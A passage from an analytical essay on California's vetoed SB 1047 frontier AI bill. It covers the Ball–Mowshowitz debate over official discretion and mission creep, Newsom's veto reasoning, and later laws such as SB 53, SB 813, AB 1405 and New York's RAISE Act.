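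The bill's clause on fines set no minimum for the injury or damage. It therefore required less than Mowshowitz described in his short summary of the bill, where he wrote that a developer could owe a fine if its violation caused or materially enabled critical harm. Suppose a developer took too little care to stop its model from helping with attacks on the power grid, and a thief used the same weakness to steal $5,000. The Attorney General could have sought a fine by proving that the developer had failed in its duty and that this caused the theft. The August amendments made fines much harder to impose, but did not limit them to catastrophes.

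### Using narrow powers for other ends

Ball and Mowshowitz had argued since February about officials' discretion in enforcing laws. Mowshowitz thought Ball's first article on the bill assumed that officials enforce every law exactly as written, in which case, he wrote, everyone would be in jail within the week. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that agencies had spent two decades stretching laws as far as they could. If officials enforce laws selectively, he argued, what matters is "whose discretion is decisive", and nobody should defend a law because they expect the officials in charge to share their priorities.

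Ball had found a tension in the defence. Mowshowitz was relying on officials' common sense to soften the law, while the answer to mission creep relies on the law's wording to restrain officials. Both can hold to some extent, since an official may decline to bring a case that the law allows but cannot win one that it does not. Neither safeguard prevents an official from bringing a valid but minor case only because the company has annoyed someone powerful.

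Mowshowitz partly accepted this in the *Q and A*. He called it an excellent exercise to imagine a law in the hands of a thoroughly hostile government, and he counted some regulatory capture among the drawbacks of any law. But he complained that critics went further and assumed that every official would act in bad faith while the courts did nothing.

Mowshowitz thought the danger of prosecution under the bill's perjury penalty for false certifications was tiny. He pointed out that federal prosecutors bring only 300 to 400 perjury cases a year among more than 80,000 criminal cases. A reader of the *Q and A* answered that the government uses such rarely enforced crimes when it wants to go after an otherwise innocent person. The reader had the stronger argument about pretext, because a low rate of prosecution is little evidence of how prosecutors choose their targets. Wiener's August amendments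 removed the perjury penalty, which was the most frightening threat available to a hostile official.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Guide* described how a hostile official might use what was left of SB 1047. In this scenario, Governor Newsom sees an image on X made by Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, decides it is a threat to democracy, and calls the Attorney General to demand a shutdown. The Attorney General reminds him that the bill deals only with catastrophic harm. The commenter expected most of the pressure to come instead through guidance and a chilling effect, and offered to bet that the Board would issue "best practices" on subjects such as misinformation and deceptive imagery. A reply called this a much weaker claim, since non-binding guidance is very different from a judge holding a company liable.

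The reply was right about the law. Guidance on misinformation would also have gone beyond the Agency's authority, which covered only the risk of critical harm. But a company might well follow improper guidance rather than challenge it, and then no court would rule on whether the guidance was lawful.

The Attorney General had stronger ways to apply pressure without going to court. Under the final text, developers had to give the Attorney General their unredacted safety protocols and audit reports on request, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could also publish a whistleblower's complaint, with confidential information removed, after deciding that this served the public interest. Every year, developers had to assess the risk that their safety measures would fall short. Ball predicted in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the state would use these assessments against companies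 that release open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

An Attorney General who wanted to help the teachers' unions could therefore have demanded an AI tutor's safety records, found a section with too little detail and asked a court for an order. The developer could probably have ended the case by rewriting the section. A fine would have been much harder to get, because a fall in school enrolment is neither an injury nor damage to property. The threat would have been delay and legal costs. For a company that has just spent $100 million on a model, a few months' delay might cost more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

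Relying on the Attorney General instead of a specialist regulator, as Ball had preferred, addressed his worry about idle staff better than his worry about political pressure. California elects its Attorney General, and a large union can offer more to a candidate than to a civil servant. But an Attorney General who wanted to harass the maker of an AI tutor could already have used the state's consumer protection and privacy laws, which apply to schools and children much more naturally than a law about weapons and cyberattacks does.

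## Whether a later law would widen the scope

Zvi Mowshowitz assured readers that the dollar thresholds could not change "without passing another law". Officials therefore could not change them, but legislators still could, and in Ball's school example legislators reward a cooperative agency with wider authority.

Passing another law can be slow and uncertain. SB 1047 took almost seven months and ten amended texts to reach the governor, who then vetoed it. A company threatened by a wider version could have fought it in legislative hearings, but it would have had no such hearing if an official had quietly stretched the guidance. Still, a bill usually needs only a simple majority in each house and the governor's signature, and California's voters can also pass laws directly by ballot initiative. After the veto, Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, begged supporters not to try an initiative.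 One reader answered that it would probably pass by a large margin. Polling made this plausible. In a survey with questions that Ball had helped write to keep them neutral, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, although few voters had thought much about the subject.

A later law could widen the bill's scope without being mission creep. If a cheaper model turned out to be able to help someone build a biological weapon, a law extending the bill to that model would serve the original purpose. A law giving the same officials a say over what AI tutors teach would be mission creep, because it would serve a different purpose.

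### Whether one law prepares the way for the next

In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that the bill was "clearly setting the stage for future regulation", and gave developers' yearly risk assessments as his example. A legislator who wanted stricter rules could have cited many admissions from the companies. Ball thought supporters therefore had to justify both the bill's immediate costs and the later steps it might enable.

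A reader of Mowshowitz's veto post, who was sorry to see the bill fail, described another way it could have led to more laws. A new fire rule for restaurants is much easier to pass when the law already defines a restaurant and inspectors know where the restaurants are than when the rule must first define one. Similarly, once a statute defines AI models and training compute, later bills can attach new duties to those definitions. The reader suspected that this was why large companies fought a bill that required so little of them. The argument works well for laws about large models, but it supports Ball's example of schools less, because a law on AI in the classroom needs definitions that SB 1047 did not contain.

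Mowshowitz replied that having no law was riskier, even for people who dislike regulation. He argued in the *Guide* that a catastrophe is more likely without one, and that legislators would respond to it hastily, knowing little about what the companies had been doing. "A crisis does not typically make good law," he wrote, and he assured the bill's opponents that they would like the result much less.

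This works only if SB 1047 would have reduced the chance of a disaster by enough to outweigh any increase in the chance of gradual expansion. Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening without the bill and always leads to a sweeping law. If there is no disaster, suppose gradual expansion still has a 5% chance of producing such a law. The total chance of a sweeping law is then 14.5%. If the bill cuts the risk of disaster to 8% but doubles the chance of gradual expansion to 10%, the total rises to 17.2%. If it raises the chance of gradual expansion only to 6%, the total falls to about 13.5%. Neither the *Guide* nor Ball's August essay estimates either effect.

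A disaster could also have happened with SB 1047 in force. Legislators would then have had published safety plans and test results to consult, which might have helped them write a better-aimed emergency law. They would also have had an existing board to which they could give new powers.

Mowshowitz welcomed the prospect of other states copying the bill. He thought that most of the compliance work would overlap, and that a state that copied a carefully written bill was less likely to invent a foolish one. His example of a bad bill was AB 3211, a California bill of the same year on labelling AI-generated content. He considered it far more harmful than SB 1047, and it had drawn almost no protest until Ball wrote about it. This is a sound reason to prefer one widely copied text to several worse ones, but the copies might not stay narrow once other legislatures began to amend them.

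He gave a similar answer to those who wanted Congress to act instead. He agreed that a federal law would be better but despaired of getting one soon. If he was wrong, he wrote, the new law would supersede California's, which he called "good". In a statement from his office after the veto, Wiener cited "Congress's continuing paralysis" as a reason for California to act. That is compatible with letting a federal law take over, but he didn't quite promise it there. A federal law replaces a state one only if Congress says so or the two conflict. A federal law that overrode SB 1047 would have ended any mission creep in Sacramento, but the federal regulator's own mission could still have grown.

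### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill was too narrow. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

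Wiener replied that the governor's veto message criticized the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while there was still time to amend it. Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom vetoed the bill because it covered only large models. He argued that a bill that also covered small models would have been more likely to be vetoed, and that Newsom had worried only weeks earlier about a chilling effect on the industry. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reason was lobbying, political calculation or a sincere belief that the bill would do harm. Ball was the only person he had found who took any of Newsom's explanation at face value.

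Mowshowitz was alarmed by the alternative Newsom seemed to favour, which was to regulate particular uses of AI. He called it "the path of madness that is bad for everyone". He argued that anyone deploying a model, however small, would face a growing list of things the model must or must not do, covering everyday harms that legislators care about a lot. Startups and academics, whom SB 1047 exempted, would have to comply, yet nobody would check whether the most capable models were dangerous before their release. He warned opponents of SB 1047 that they would regret killing it, and he praised Ball for seeing the same danger.

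Newsom was asking for wider coverage when California had no frontier AI regulator to lobby for it, so the pressure that Ball expected a regulator to pass on was already reaching him in other ways. But even if politicians would want to regulate AI in schools and hospitals without a frontier AI office, having one might make it easier.

### What California enacted afterwards

The laws that followed show what legislators did without the Frontier Model Division, and so whether broader rules depended on a narrow law passing first. They are not evidence of how the division would have behaved, because it never existed.

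Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025) reports that the law uses a test based on training compute and requires more detailed disclosures from developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The table compares the law with the final text of SB 1047.

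| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP, if their revenue exceeds $500 million; others have lighter duties |
| Harms | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from listed causes, plus "other grave harms" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from listed causes only |
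| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can change the definitions | Government Operations Agency, for the FLOP figures | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Who enforces | Attorney General, with fines tied to training costs | Attorney General, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is narrower on most of these points. It has no catch-all category of harm and no new board, and it does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Developers mainly have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. But SB 53 covers some developers that SB 1047 would not have. A company with $600 million of revenue that spends $70 million on a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP has the full duties under SB 53 but would have had none under SB 1047. A startup with little revenue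 that spends $150 million on such a run has only the lighter duties under SB 53 but would have had all of the duties in SB 1047.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 supports Mowshowitz's doubts about the SB 1047 veto message. Like SB 1047, SB 53 singles out models by the computing used to train them, regardless of whether anyone uses them in a high-risk setting. But Newsom could fairly say that he had obtained the evidence he wanted. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the law as a response to a report from experts he had convened, and as filling a gap left by the federal government.

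Mowshowitz had also predicted that rejecting SB 1047 would probably not lead to a better bill. Whether SB 53 is better depends on the reader's aims. Ball's complaint about a new body of AI regulators does not apply to SB 53, but SB 53 offers less than SB 1047 did to someone who wanted a court to be able to stop a dangerous release.

California also adopted broader rules on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on auditing AI. SB 813's definition of artificial intelligence covers almost any AI system, with no minimum size, cost or severity of harm. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency, which would have housed SB 1047's board, has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene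 working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and revise its criteria as technology changes.

A critic could call this the expected drift from catastrophes to AI in general, but the statute explicitly makes hiring one of these auditors optional, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary. Companies will still feel some pressure to take part, since a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

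Earlier drafts of SB 813 went further. In the first version listed in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies designated by the Attorney General could certify AI models and give their developers a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits. A later draft replaced these bodies with an AI Standards and Safety Commission that would have charged fees and shared its expertise with other state agencies. In a version analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would also have written an "advanced safety standard" that measured how effective and reliable AI systems were, as well as how safe. This would have made it a general AI standards office, much closer than SB 1047's board to what Ball feared. Legislators removed it before passing the bill, much as Wiener had removed the Division from SB 1047.

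AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version, describes minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025) lists Wiener as a coauthor in April 2025. He had promised to confine SB 1047 to catastrophes, and AB 1405 reached well beyond them. But it was a separate bill, and he had said in 2024 that California could deal with other AI harms through separate bills.

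The auditing measures, AB 1405 and SB 813, seem to have come out of the same debate as SB 53 rather than out of SB 53 itself. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 on 21 February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. McNerney's office traces SB 813 to a recommendation of the governor's expert panel, whose report also shaped SB 53.

California regulated children's use of AI, the subject of Ball's example, through separate legislation rather than its frontier AI law. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed laws requiring companies to assess risks before launching new chatbots, with fines of up to $1 million per child for companies that harm children. This fits Mowshowitz's forecast of more rules on how AI is used, though the veto may not have caused them, since Newsom was already signing such bills in the month before he rejected SB 1047.

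### New York and the federal government

New York did create an oversight office. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covers large frontier developers and places the office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess those developers and publish annual reports. This is the nearest thing to a real test of Ball's argument, because it gives public employees a permanent job focused on frontier AI. The law is due to take effect only in January 2027, so nobody can yet say whether they will look for other things to do. The office does show that one state can create a regulator even after another has removed one from its bill. Three states have now enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

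In his SB 53 signing message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Newsom wrote that if national standards matched or exceeded California's, "subsequent action will be necessary" to align the two and spare companies duplicate rules. That is more cautious than Mowshowitz's "Good", since it leaves California with a decision to make.

Several federal proposals had appeared by June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, lists a White House executive order, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and a blueprint from OpenAI, all within about a week. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is accurate, federal officials have been using a power over releases that SB 1047 never gave to its Division or its board, and opponents who feared official discretion face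 it even though the bill was defeated.

### Ball's later proposal

Ball himself moved towards regulation of frontier developers. He wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar whom Mowshowitz had cited in defence of SB 1047. They argue that frontier AI regulation should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample clause would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They do not endorse a particular set of duties for those companies.

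They argue that SB 1047's threshold would soon have needed changing. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Models like it gain much of their ability from computing done while they answer a question, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. Training compute is also hard to define, because officials would have to decide whether it includes failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Two states with the same threshold might decide differently, which weakens Mowshowitz's hope that copies of SB 1047 would work smoothly together.

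Ball and Ramakrishnan largely agree with Mowshowitz about rules on how AI is used. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a business advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

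Their proposal also bears on the "another law" argument. Whenever a threshold goes out of date, legislators have to reopen the statute or let officials adjust the threshold, and either gives interest groups a chance to ask for more. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, so a rule based on company spending should need fewer revisions. It would also let officials examine more of what each company does. They want regulation to address how developers guard their algorithms, vet their staff and use models internally, most of which a rule about individual models would miss.
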